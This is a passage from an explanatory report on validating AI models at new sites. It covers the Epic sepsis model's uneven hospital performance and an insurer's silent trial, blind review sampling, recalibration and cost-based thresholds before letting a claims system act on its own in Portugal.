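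Some of the variation came from differences between patients. The model did better where more cases of sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two large referral hospitals, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Laboratory delays may also have contributed. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it in that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare. The model had no usable score for these patients in time, and the AUROC figures leave them out, so a hospital with slow blood tests could get much less from the model than its AUROC suggests.

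The study can't show how the second version performs without local adjustment, because every site had adjusted it. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Starting at a new site

Suppose the insurer takes over a travel insurer in Portugal and wants to use its system there. It should first compare conditions there with those at home, using the fields in its confidence records, which include the model and prompt versions, the policy wording, the languages of the documents, the answers available to the system, and the point at which documents reach it. If the system has flagged few letters as outside its intended range at home but flags most of those in Portugal, the insurer has good reason to stop and test how well the system reads Portuguese. The insurer shouldn't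 proceed just because the comparison finds no differences, since two contexts can have identical logs and very different error rates.

The insurer should then run the system silently. The system judges every new claim and stores its output, but the Portuguese staff decide the claims as usual, without seeing that output. The output then can't influence the outcomes used to assess it, as in the sepsis audit by Dutta and colleagues. The trial should last long enough to cover the usual range of claims, because a trial run only in February would include many skiing injuries and few summer cancellations.

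During the trial, the software should draw a random sample of claims for blind review, as described earlier. The size of the sample depends on what the insurer wants to learn. If 70% of the judgements are right, these are the approximate margins of error for that figure:

| Claims checked | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 | 22 points either way |
| 50 | 13 points either way |
| 200 | 6 points either way |

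Afrin and Shihab's results suggest that 16 outcomes can be enough to fit a formula with one adjustable number, but 16 are far too few to show that the formula worked. The insurer could use 100 of its 200 checked claims to fit the formula and the other 100 to compare three sets of confidence values: the originals, those adjusted with the formula from home, and those adjusted with the local formula. If the locally adjusted values have no better Brier score than the originals, the insurer should keep the originals until it has more outcomes. Even with local labels, temperature scaling gave worse results in 9% of the judges' transfers.

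The insurer has to set the threshold last, because it depends on the recalibrated values and on local costs. With the costs used earlier, €20 for a review and €200 for an error, the system may act alone only where at least 90% of its judgements are right. If the Portuguese claims resemble the insurer's other travel claims, no confidence value will meet that standard, and staff should keep reading every claim. If some values do, the insurer should confirm the result on claims that it didn't use to choose the threshold. It should then let the system act alone first where mistakes cost least, such as on small payments, rather than on refusals.

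The random checks should continue after the launch, since customers, policies and staff habits change. When the supplier releases a new model version, the insurer can save much of the work if its reviewers recorded the correct answer for each claim, not just whether the old system was right. Those answers still apply because whether the policy covers a claim doesn't depend on the model. The insurer can run the new version on the same 200 stored files and measure its accuracy and calibration against the reviewers' answers before using it on live claims.
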